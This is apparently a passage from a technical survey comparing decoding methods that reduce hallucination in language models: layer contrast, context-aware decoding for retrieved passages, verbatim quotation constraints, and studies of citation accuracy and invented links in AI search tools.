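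Contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the amateur had the opposite effect. The 33B model declined to comment on 62.7% of the questions, and only 18.5% of its replies were false. Chuang and colleagues think this is because the instructions include "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and the larger model follows instructions better than the 7B model, so the subtraction amplified that reply. The choice between DoLa and contrastive decoding depends on how much harm a false claim does. If a true answer earns one point and a false one loses one, DoLa scores higher on the 33B model, but contrastive decoding scores higher if a false answer loses three points.

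DoLa's other gains were smaller. It added up to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, and 1 to 3 points on GSM8K's math problems for all but the 7B model. It took at most 8% more time per token. Choosing the early layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. The best range to choose from was late layers for TruthfulQA's short answers and early layers for longer text and reasoning, so an operator needs test questions that resemble the real ones to select the range.

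Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, repeated the multiple-choice test on the same four models plus Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. DoLa raised MC1 by 2 to 9 points on all six. Their variant, which picks the early layer based on where the model's attention falls, mostly improved MC2. On LLaMA-7B, one version scored 62.8 on MC2, compared with 56.5 for DoLa, but slightly lower than DoLa on MC1.

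### Other sources of contrast

A deliberately worsened model may be a better amateur than an early layer. Induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) trains a copy of the model on false statements, or prompts it to make things up, and subtracts its predictions from the original's. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report MC1 gains of 8 points for Llama 2 7B Chat and 20 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A fine-tuned copy requires extra training and has to run alongside the original. *DHI* (2026) removes the need for false training data by changing the training objective so that the copy learns to hallucinate from accurate text.

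In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) temporarily make the model worse, without any training, by blocking attention to punctuation in the early layers and to meaningful words in the middle ones. They then subtract the disrupted prediction from the normal one. For a question about the most popular sport in Japan, the disruption changed Llama 2's answer from "Baseball" to "Sumo", so the subtraction should favour "Baseball". They report better results on several tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3.

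SLED (self logits evolution decoding) makes a gentler correction than DoLa, adjusting the last layer's logits rather than replacing them with a ratio. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), SLED compares these logits with those of earlier layers to estimate what the model knows but underexpresses, then moves the final logits in that direction. A setting called the evolution rate controls the size of the step. Google Research's *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* stresses that SLED uses every layer and needs no outside data.

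He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line through each token's logits from lower to higher layers and use the trend to adjust the token's probability. They report gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. The method will also favour a token whose logits rise steadily for the wrong reason.

### Retests on newer small models

DoLa's central assumption seems not to hold in newer models. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the early-layer predictions that DoLa uses in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 trivia questions. Entropy is high when a prediction spreads its probability evenly. It averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the early layer. A perfectly even spread over the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give 11.76, so the early layer was hardly predicting anything. On average,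 fewer than one of its top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

Dividing by a nearly constant number leaves the ranking of tokens almost unchanged, so DoLa should then usually pick the same token as greedy decoding. This fits the results on short factual questions, where DoLa raised the share of exact matches from 67.0% to 67.3% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.3% on Natural Questions.

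Yu and colleagues built a more informative amateur by skipping some of the model's layers. To choose them, they removed one layer at a time and picked those whose removal most reduced the MC1 score on TruthfulQA. The amateur skips those layers but still runs the last ones, which sharpen the prediction. Its entropy was 2.27, and on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matched the full model's.

With this amateur, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 37% to 79%. Most of the change came from informativeness, which rose from 42% to 85%, while truthfulness rose only from 89% to 93%. Scores on the short factual questions rose by only 0.5 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. If models held many facts that ordinary decoding failed to bring out, these two scores should have risen much more. The method probably has more effect on how readily a model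 answers than on which facts it can recall. Yu and colleagues also chose the layers using questions from TruthfulQA, which may favour that test.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods, including DoLa, SLED, END and ActLCD, on three instruction-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. END reweights tokens by how their probabilities change across layers. ActLCD comes from *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025). The table shows the share of supported facts in biographies, measured with FActScore.

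| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.1% | 47.0% | 40.7% |
| DoLa | 47.3% | 45.6% | 28.6% |
| SLED | 49.3% | 45.0% | 39.1% |
| END | 37.2% | 21.6% | 38.3% |
| ActLCD | 43.2% | 46.7% | 40.9% |
| DESCAPE | 67.2% | 47.9% | 40.8% |

The comparison covered five tests. Judged by one main score per test, DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in 13 of the 15 combinations of test and model, and SLED did worse in 11. On FreshQA, whose answers change over time, DoLa cut Llama's accuracy from 30.0% to 16.8%.

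Ryu and colleagues propose DESCAPE, which finds the block of layers that contributes most to correct answers (layers 12 to 18 in Llama) and estimates how much a token's log probability would fall without it. DESCAPE gives the token a bonus for a moderate fall and a penalty for a very large one, because unusually large falls were more common among false tokens. PruneCD measures nearly the same quantity but always rewards a larger fall. The two rules therefore disagree about tokens that lose more than about 95% of their probability without those layers. Either at least one rule is wrong about such tokens, or the right rule differs between models. DESCAPE gained 20 points on Llama's biographies, but its gains on the other two models were below one point.

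The retests also contradict each other. On the same Llama model and TruthfulQA measure, Yu and colleagues found that DoLa raised the score from 37.3% to 52.6%, while Ryu and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 44.4% to 39.3%. Both groups were promoting a competing method, and the choice of layers, prompt and rater can each shift the result. SLED also needs careful setup. The ActLCD team had to update SLED's code for newer models, with help from the original team, and tuned its settings separately for each model.

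### When the prompt contains a different fact

A decoding method that strengthens a model's parametric knowledge may make the model rely less on the text in its prompt. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on two chat versions of Llama 2 in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*. Theirs is the most independent of these tests because they were not promoting a competing method. Besides decoding methods, they tested ITI and TruthX, which edit the model's internal activations.

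The test of context-faithfulness used MQuAKE, a set of questions that each require several facts, and put altered facts in the prompt. In one prompt, the altered facts are that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the US is German. The model is asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. Only "German" counts as correct, and to reach it the model must combine the altered facts with facts from its training. The last column below gives the accuracy when the prompt also contained three worked examples.

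| Model and method | MC1 | MC2 | FActScore | Accuracy on altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary decoding | 37.6 | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.5 |
| with DoLa | 32.9 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| with ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| with ITI | 37.0 | 54.7 | 62.4 | 51.9 |
| with TruthX | 54.2 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, ordinary decoding | 37.7 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 78.3 |
| with DoLa | 37.3 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
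| with contrastive decoding | 28.2 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| with ICD | 45.6 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| with ITI | 38.9 | 53.4 | 55.3 | 64.3 |

DoLa did not reliably improve factuality. On the 7B model, MC1 fell by 4.7 points while MC2 rose by 6.2, so true answers received a larger share of the score but ranked first less often. On the 13B model, FActScore rose by 7.3 points, but the model answered only 55.8% of prompts, down from 77.0%. FActScore ignores abstentions, so the score may have risen simply because the model gave no answer about the people it had the least information on. ICD did better. It raised MC1 by 8.7 points on the 7B model, close to the gain Zhang and colleagues had reported.

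All the methods reduced accuracy on altered facts, by 14 to 42 percentage points. More worked examples raised every score but didn't close the gap with ordinary decoding. With ten examples, the 7B model scored 81.3% with ordinary decoding and 66.5% with DoLa. Bi and colleagues also tried MeLLo, which splits each question into steps and checks each answer against the stored changes. Even with MeLLo, DoLa reduced accuracy from 54.5% to 39.4% on the 7B model and from 63.8% to 35.6% on the 13B model.

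Some of these errors may have little to do with the model's memory. The questions need several steps of reasoning, which a changed decoding rule can disrupt. Bi and colleagues also counted some answers as unfaithful partly because their format didn't match the examples. But the token probabilities suggest that memory is a major cause. On 2,000 questions, every method lowered the average probability of the new fact's token and raised that of the remembered fact's token.

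The way DoLa works suggests why. Chuang and colleagues observed that predictions for words copied from the question settle by the middle layers. If predictions for words copied from a passage do the same, those words will have low ratios. Suppose a passage gives the Tessel Bridge's opening year as 1932, but the model's training texts gave it as 1935. Between the early layer and the last, the probability of 1932 rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and that of 1935 rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The ratios are 1.2 and 6, so DoLa selects 1935 instead of the passage's 1932.

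DoLa and similar methods are a poor match for retrieval, because the retrieved passage is often newer or more specific than the model's memory, and rejecting it defeats the purpose of the search. A model that rejects the altered facts in this test could still be called more factual, since those facts are false in the real world. Context-aware decoding uses a subtraction similar to DoLa's, but to increase the passage's influence on the output.

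### Missing facts and larger models

None of these methods adds information. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct false information the model learned in training. If the model never learned someone's birthday, the predictions from all its layers are guesses, and contrasting two layers only favours one guess over another. Ryu and colleagues note that DESCAPE doesn't distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it has but fails to express. In an example from the ActLCD study, a model was asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. With both greedy decoding and SLED, it correctly stated that the event is for athletes with disabilities but concluded that Blue could not take part, apparently because it failed to recall or use the fact that he has a disability.

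Ranade's method, TRACE, compares the scores of ready-made answers across all of a model's layers. Depending on the pattern of scores, it keeps the last layer's choice, returns to an earlier layer's choice, or combines the last layer's scores with a summary of the other layers. Ranade tested it on 15 open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest models in the experiments that compare layers. With the same settings throughout, TRACE raised MC1 for every model on each of three tests, by 12.3 points on average. On TruthfulQA, MC1 rose from 35.7 to 40.6 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 29.7 to 36.6 for Llama-3.3-70B.

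The average overstates how much more these models can recall. The gain was about 6.7 points on TruthfulQA and much larger on two tests from HaluEval, which pairs a correct answer or summary with an invented one. Random guessing would get half of these pairs right, yet 13 of the 15 models scored below 50% on the summaries before correction. The usual scoring must favor something about the invented summaries, perhaps their wording or length, and TRACE may gain many of its points by undoing that bias. It also took 2.3 times as long on average. Because TRACE can only choose from a list of answers, Ranade's results don't show whether it would reduce false claims in text a model writes itself.

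Layer-contrast methods need the model's internal vectors, and even simple contrastive decoding needs the probabilities of many possible tokens at every step. Companies that offer their models only as an online service don't normally provide these, so outside researchers have to work with open models. These companies could apply the methods to their own models, but none of the experiments above includes a leading commercial model, so it is unknown whether the methods would help the models that most people use.

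## Decoding methods that favour the retrieved text

A model may repeat what it learned in training even when a retrieved passage corrects it. Context-aware decoding tries to prevent this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passage and amplifying the difference. This favours the passage over what the model learned in training, which is the opposite of the trade-off Bi and colleagues found in DoLa and similar methods.

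### Running the model with and without the passage

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the method. The model predicts each token y twice, once from the question x and the retrieved context c, and once from the question alone. Both runs also include the answer so far. The program combines the two sets of logits and turns the result into probabilities in the usual way, a calculation called softmax:

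new probabilities = softmax[(1 + a) × logit(y|c,x) − a × logit(y|x)]

The setting a controls the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose a user asks when the fictional Corran Theatre opened. The retrieved passage gives 1934, but many of the training texts gave the planned year, 1932. With the passage, the model assigns 0.45 to 1934 and 0.55 to 1932, so greedy decoding produces the outdated year. Without the passage, it assigns 0.10 and 0.90. When a = 1, the formula amounts to squaring each probability with the passage and dividing by the probability without it. This gives 0.45²/0.10 = 2.03 for 1934 and 0.55²/0.90 = 0.34 for 1932. After scaling to sum to 1, these become 0.86 and 0.14, so greedy decoding now produces 1934.

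The passage multiplies the odds of 1934 against 1932 by about 7.4, and the formula multiplies them by the same factor again. The method can therefore only strengthen an effect the passage already has.

If the theatre instead opened in 1932 and the passage contains a misprint, the probabilities are the same, so 1934 again ends up with 0.86. Ordinary greedy decoding would have given the right year, but context-aware decoding replaces it with the passage's error, producing an answer that the passage supports but that is false.

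Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for summaries and a = 1 for tests in which the context contradicts the model's knowledge. One of these tests, NQ-Swap, takes questions from Natural Questions, replaces the answer in the supporting document with another name, and counts only the replacement as correct. LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Its summaries of news articles improved from 76.8 to 87.8 on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

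Most of the models in these tests were trained only to continue text and often ignored the passage. FLAN-T5 11B, which was also trained to follow instructions, gained much less on NQ-Swap, where its score rose from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original documents, its score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

### Why a fixed strength breaks correct answers

If the passage and the model's memory agree, the two predictions should be nearly identical, and subtracting one should change little. Errors come from words that are improbable in both runs but much more improbable without the passage. Suppose the question asks which actor played a character. The actor's name has a probability of 0.90 in both runs, while the character's name has 0.05 with the passage and 0.001 without it. With a = 1, the actor's name scores 0.90 and the character's name scores 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5, so the system answers with the character's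 name.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a real case like this. Llama-3.1-8B was asked who plays Zooey in the film "I Love You, Man" and given a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Ordinary sampling produced "Rashida Jones", but context-aware decoding produced "Zooey Rice". A plausibility limit like DoLa's would prevent the error in the earlier numerical example, since 0.05 is less than a tenth of 0.90, but Shi and colleagues' formula doesn't include one.

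### Adjusting the strength to the disagreement

Later methods try to apply the contrast only where it is needed. COIECD, from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, makes this decision for each candidate token. It starts from the difference

−log p(y|c,x) − H

The first term measures how surprising the token is when the model has the passage, and H is the entropy of the model's prediction without it. If the difference falls within a normal range, COIECD treats the token as free of conflict. At the recommended setting of a = 1, such a token gets the model's ordinary score given the passage, and any other token gets the context-aware score.

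With LLaMA2-13B on Natural Questions, fixed context-aware decoding lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 67.5% on questions where the passage and the model agreed, while COIECD scored 72.4%. Where they disagreed, ordinary decoding scored 38.5%, the fixed method 40.5% and COIECD 39.9%. COIECD avoided most of the fixed method's loss and kept most of its gain, though that gain was only 2 points.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, instead vary a continuously. At each token they set it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, the measure that DoLa uses to choose a layer:

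a = JSD(p(y|x), p(y|c,x))

They calculate it with logarithms to base 2, so its maximum is 1, reached when the predictions have no token in common. In the actor example, a is only about 0.03 if all other words are treated as a single word, and the actor's name stays far ahead. In the theatre example, a is 0.12, which raises the probability of 1934 from 45% to 51%, just enough to change the answer.

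Wang and colleagues tested both situations. They used NQ-Swap for passages that conflict with the model, and a second set for passages that agree with it, into which they had put Llama 3 70B's own answers.

| Method | Correct when the passage contradicts the model | Correct when the passage agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
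| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoided nearly all the damage but achieved less than half of the fixed method's gain. Across five sets of questions, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.6% with AdaCAD and 59.2% with the fixed method, even when the fixed method used the best a for each dataset.

AdaCAD also helped with longer text. When Llama 3 70B summarised dialogues such as council meetings, its score for consistency with the source was 76.7 with greedy decoding, 83.9 with fixed context-aware decoding and 85.1 with AdaCAD. The two predictions tend to be similar at the start of a long answer, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.3 for a in these tests.

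CoCoA (Confidence- and Context-Aware Adaptive Decoding) adds two signals to a measure of disagreement: how much the passage reduces entropy, and how far the top token leads the second when the passage is present. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, turn these into a weight λ between 0 and 1:

q(y) ∝ p(y|c,x)^λ × p(y|x)^(1−λ)

Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama 3 8B's average on six question sets from 60.4% to 71.7%, compared with 62.5% for AdaCAD. But they write that greater conflict should raise λ, while their equation lowers it. A weight of at most 1 also can't give the passage more influence than it has in ordinary decoding, which makes the reported rise from 47.8% to 79.2% on NQ-Swap hard to explain. The code that produced the results probably differs from the published formulas.

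Other versions use different signals. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) uses the model's attention to predict conflict for a whole sentence and adjusts the contrast accordingly. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an earlier method that handles several retrieved documents by comparing the predictions made from different documents and giving more weight to those that seem useful for the next token. The contrast between the two runs can also be used to flag unsupported words without changing them, and a detector called Lookback Lens uses attention for the same purpose.

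### When the passage is wrong

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put these methods into one formula:

q(y) ∝ p(y|c,x)^τ × p(y|x)^(1−τ)

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, and at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the passage. Context-aware decoding sets τ to 1 + a, and AdaCAD sets it to 1 plus the divergence. Both can only increase the passage's influence, so they make matters worse when the passage is wrong. (Jiang and colleagues list CoCoA's exponent as λ plus a constant, which would also let it exceed 1.)

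Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move τ in either direction. It compares the highest token probability when the model is given the passage to the highest when it isn't. If the passage raises this probability, τ is 1 plus the divergence. Otherwise, τ is 1 minus the divergence.

NWCAD, the method in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), usually chooses between the predictions made with and without the passage instead of combining them. It uses the prediction without the passage if the two are similar and that prediction has a clear favourite. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, unless that prediction has no clear favourite, in which case it uses a contrastive method. It used the contrastive method for only 1–2% of tokens. Removing that step hardly changed the results in a small test, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right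 prediction.

The theatre example gives a different result with each rule.

| Method | Probability of 1934 | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 45% | 1932 |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 86% | 1934 |
| AdaCAD | 51% | 1934 |
| ARR | 39% | 1932 |
| NWCAD | 10% | 1932 |

The probabilities are the same whether the passage is correct or misprinted, so every method in the table gives the right answer in one case and the wrong answer in the other. A rule based on confidence helps only to the extent that models tend to be more confident when they are right.

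For each of four models, Jiang and colleagues picked facts that the model reliably knew and supplied a passage with a false answer. Greedy decoding gave the true answer in only 1–5% of cases. For example, it followed a passage that gave Lyon as the capital of France. Context-aware decoding gave the true answer in less than 1% of cases. ARR did clearly better, but still gave the true answer in only 16–33%.

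ARR also made models less likely to follow correct passages in some tests. On Natural Questions, where the passages were correct, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.4% with greedy decoding to 48.4% with ARR. When a correct passage contradicted incorrect information in the model's memory, ARR scored 2 to 4 points below greedy decoding on three of the four models and 15.5 points above it on the fourth, Llama 3 8B.

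In the same experiments, fixed context-aware decoding and CoCoA had lower average scores than greedy decoding on all four models. CoCoA reduced Llama 3 8B's average from 35.4% to 23.5%, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues had reported a gain of 11 points on a different mix of tests. Both papers tested greedy decoding on TriviaQA and reported widely different scores, so their prompts or scoring must have differed.

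Some of the losses came from answers that were too long or too short. The contrast also changes the probability of the token that ends an answer, and exact-match scoring rejects any extra or missing words. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B correctly answered Sudan but then copied a long sentence from the passage, which would hardly matter to a user. Qwen2.5-7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", which is a wrong answer.

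### Instructions, training and recent models

A developer can also tell the model to follow the passage. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared this "strict prompt" with decoding methods. They averaged each model's scores on ordinary passages and on counterfactual ones, which contradict what is true or commonly known. The first row covers six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

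| Model | Ordinary sampling | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | Strict prompt | Accept-or-Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six smaller models | 67.5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 74.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 68.6 | 60.1 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 67.9 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.9 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 78.2 |

Context-aware decoding did better than the strict prompt on the six smaller models, about the same on Qwen3-32B, and worse on the other three. On Llama 3.1 70B it gained nothing, while the prompt gained 4.5 points. The prompt also adds almost no computation. NWCAD, which protects the model's own answers, gained only 0.2 points on the six smaller models because it rarely made them answer from a counterfactual passage when they would not otherwise have done so.

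Combining the strict prompt with context-aware decoding sharpened the trade-off. On the six smaller models, the combination gained 9.6 points on counterfactual passages and lost 3.6 points on ordinary ones.

Lee and colleagues' method, Accept-or-Repair, first samples an answer normally and keeps it if the same words occur in the passage. If they don't, it generates another answer with context-aware decoding, and then by contrasting opposite instructions. It also rejects a new answer that matches the one the model gives without the passage, if the passage favours a different one. On the six smaller models, it gained 12.5 points on counterfactual passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones.

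Checking the answer and retrying contributed more to that gain than contrastive decoding did. When the retries were new samples under the strict prompt, without contrastive decoding, the average fell from 74.9 to 71.9, still well above the 67.5 for ordinary sampling. The check suits these tests unusually well because most of the correct answers are short phrases copied from the passage. Longer answers paraphrase and combine facts, so word matching can't show whether the passage supports them.

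*Two Views, Two Strengths* also shows decoding adding something to a good prompt. Its method, factorized contrastive decoding, uses three runs: the normal prompt, one with the opposite instruction (to ignore the passage), and one with an unrelated passage. If ℓ is a token's log probability in the normal run, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E are its log probabilities with the changed instruction and the changed passage, the score is

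s = ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ_E)

The three-run method gives the instruction the larger weight because the instruction matters mainly when the passage contradicts the model's memory, so amplifying it does little harm in other cases. On the same six smaller models, a strict instruction raised the NQ-Swap score from 56.9 to 60.3, and adding the three-run method raised it to 66.8. Lee and colleagues warn that the method also makes models follow false passages, so a system should check its sources first.

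These gains require extra computation for every answer. Context-aware decoding makes two predictions for each token, which Yuan and colleagues count as double the computation. *Accept or Repair* reports only an 18% increase in total tokens processed, because the second prompt leaves out the passage. The Accept-or-Repair method processes 71% more tokens than ordinary sampling. The three-run method takes 3.1 times as long because every run includes a passage.

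Training a model to follow its context does most of the extra computation once, before the model is used. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that such training can have a large effect. FLAN-T5 11B scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without any special decoding, while LLaMA-30B reached only 37.7% with it. But FLAN-T5's training had included Natural Questions, from which NQ-Swap comes, so the comparison overstates the benefit. Some earlier projects trained small models on passages with altered facts. Yuan and colleagues warn that this kind of training can damage a model's general language ability. When the passage is false, a model trained to follow it is more likely to repeat the error, as it would be with decoding methods that favour the passage.

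Like the experiments on layer contrast, these did not test contrastive decoding on leading commercial models. Tao and Agrawal could test GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 only with ordinary decoding. They selected questions that the models answered correctly from memory, then added passages with related but wrong details, such as a nearby year. Both models then got some of the questions wrong. Simply amplifying the passage's influence would probably make this error more common.

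### Quotations that must match the source

All the methods above only make words from the passage more or less likely, whereas a hard constraint can guarantee that a quotation is verbatim. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure. Before the system chooses each token, a separate program checks every token in the vocabulary against a rule and gives any token that would break it a probability of zero. The system then chooses from the rest. The rule usually describes a format, such as the syntax of a programming language. For quotations, it can require that everything between the quotation marks appears as one continuous stretch of the source.

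A retrieved passage might read, "The Tessel Bridge opened in 1932. Its main span measures 310 metres." When the model opens a quotation, the program allows only word sequences that occur in the passage. "Its main span" occurs only once, so the next token must be "measures" or a closing quotation mark. After "measures", the model might give a probability of 0.90 to 301, the true figure, and only 0.02 to 310. The program removes 301, so the quotation can continue only with 310, which matches the passage exactly but repeats its error.

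The constraint doesn't make a quotation relevant either. If someone asks who designed a bridge and the passage doesn't say, the system can still quote the opening year as if that answered the question. A quotation can also mislead by leaving out context. If an inspector wrote "I found no evidence that the bridge was unsafe", the system could quote only "the bridge was unsafe". Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but an important qualification may be in the next sentence. The constraint also doesn't apply to the words around the quotation, so the model can attribute a real quotation to the wrong person or draw a conclusion that the quotation doesn't support.

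Lee and colleagues tried a related constraint in *Accept or Repair*, adding a third retry that combined the strict prompt with context-aware decoding and allowed only stretches of the passage as answers. This raised the average on the six smaller models from 74.9 to 76.1. The method suited the tasks, since most asked for a short answer that the passage contains.

A developer without access to token probabilities can get the same guarantee by searching the source for each finished quotation and rejecting any that doesn't match. This works with any commercial model, though the model may need several attempts to produce a quotation that matches.

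## Citations as a sign of support

Search products and research agents usually cite a source for each claim in their answers, using a number or link. Many systems add these citations without checking that the source supports the claim, though a reader may take the citation as a sign that it does.

### How systems attach citations

Many systems have the model write citations as it answers. The prompt numbers the retrieved passages and includes an instruction to end each claim with the number of its source. The model generates that number the same way it generates words, so nothing guarantees that the cited passage contains the claim.

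Other systems write the answer first, then search for a passage that matches each sentence and link to it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such a citation can't reflect how the model arrived at the claim, because the claim already existed. The linked passage may still support the claim. *VeriCite* (2025) adds a check to systems that cite sources while drafting the answer. An entailment model tests each statement against the passages it cites, and the system discards the statements that fail.

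A developer can also get citations from the model's interface as character positions in a document. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, give the example of Anthropic's Citations API. For the passage about the Tessel Bridge, a citation to characters 35 to 68 would point to "Its main span measures 310 metres." The product can show that sentence beside the claim, so the reader doesn't have to search a whole page. As with verbatim quotations, the sentence is certain to exist in the source but may not support the claim.

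### Precision and recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim they accompany. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. For example, an answer might give the Tessel Bridge's opening year, span and designer, citing the same passage for each, and add without a citation that the bridge carries a railway. If the passage supports only the year and the span, precision is 2/3 (67%) and recall is 2/4 (50%). The span counts as supported in both measures, even if the passage's figure is wrong.

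Citation precision can be high even when the most important claim has no source. Wallat and colleagues asked a model how long a character was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" and none to the answer, "three months". If all five citations were correct, precision would be 100%.

### Dead and invented links

Some citations fail before anyone reads the source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in March 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in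 the first three results.

The tools tended to give wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. Some invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. The paid tools gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested every link in the answers of ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed a link as invented if the archive had no copy to show that the page had once existed. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% were both dead and missing from the archive.

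Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that search and answer directly. But the study included only two agents, and the whole difference came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page missing from it would count as invented.

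Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links, so that the models could replace bad ones before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not exact. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, and Rao and colleagues also class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is impossible if only 0.6% were dead. Still, most of the bad links disappeared. The tool tests only whether a page exists, so a model can still cite a live page that doesn't contain the claim.

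### Working links to pages without the claim

Onweller and colleagues tested for this directly by having 14 models write research reports on 130 questions, using web search. A program extracted each claim with its citation, fetched the cited page, and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows results for seven of the 11 commercial models.

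| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 commercial models cited working links at least 94% of the time and pages on the right topic at least 80% of the time, but the cited pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's sources would look relevant at a glance, but only about half of the relevant pages supported the claim.

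Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, and found that the share of citations that supported their claims fell further when the agents searched more.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

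Throughout this test, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. An agent that searches more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The study doesn't report how many citations each figure is based on, so the large drops at the two ends of GPT-5.4's range could partly be chance.

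The method may also understate support. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the same limit applied to the support judge, although their published algorithm passes the same page content to both. If the limit did apply, the support judge would have missed any evidence further down the page.

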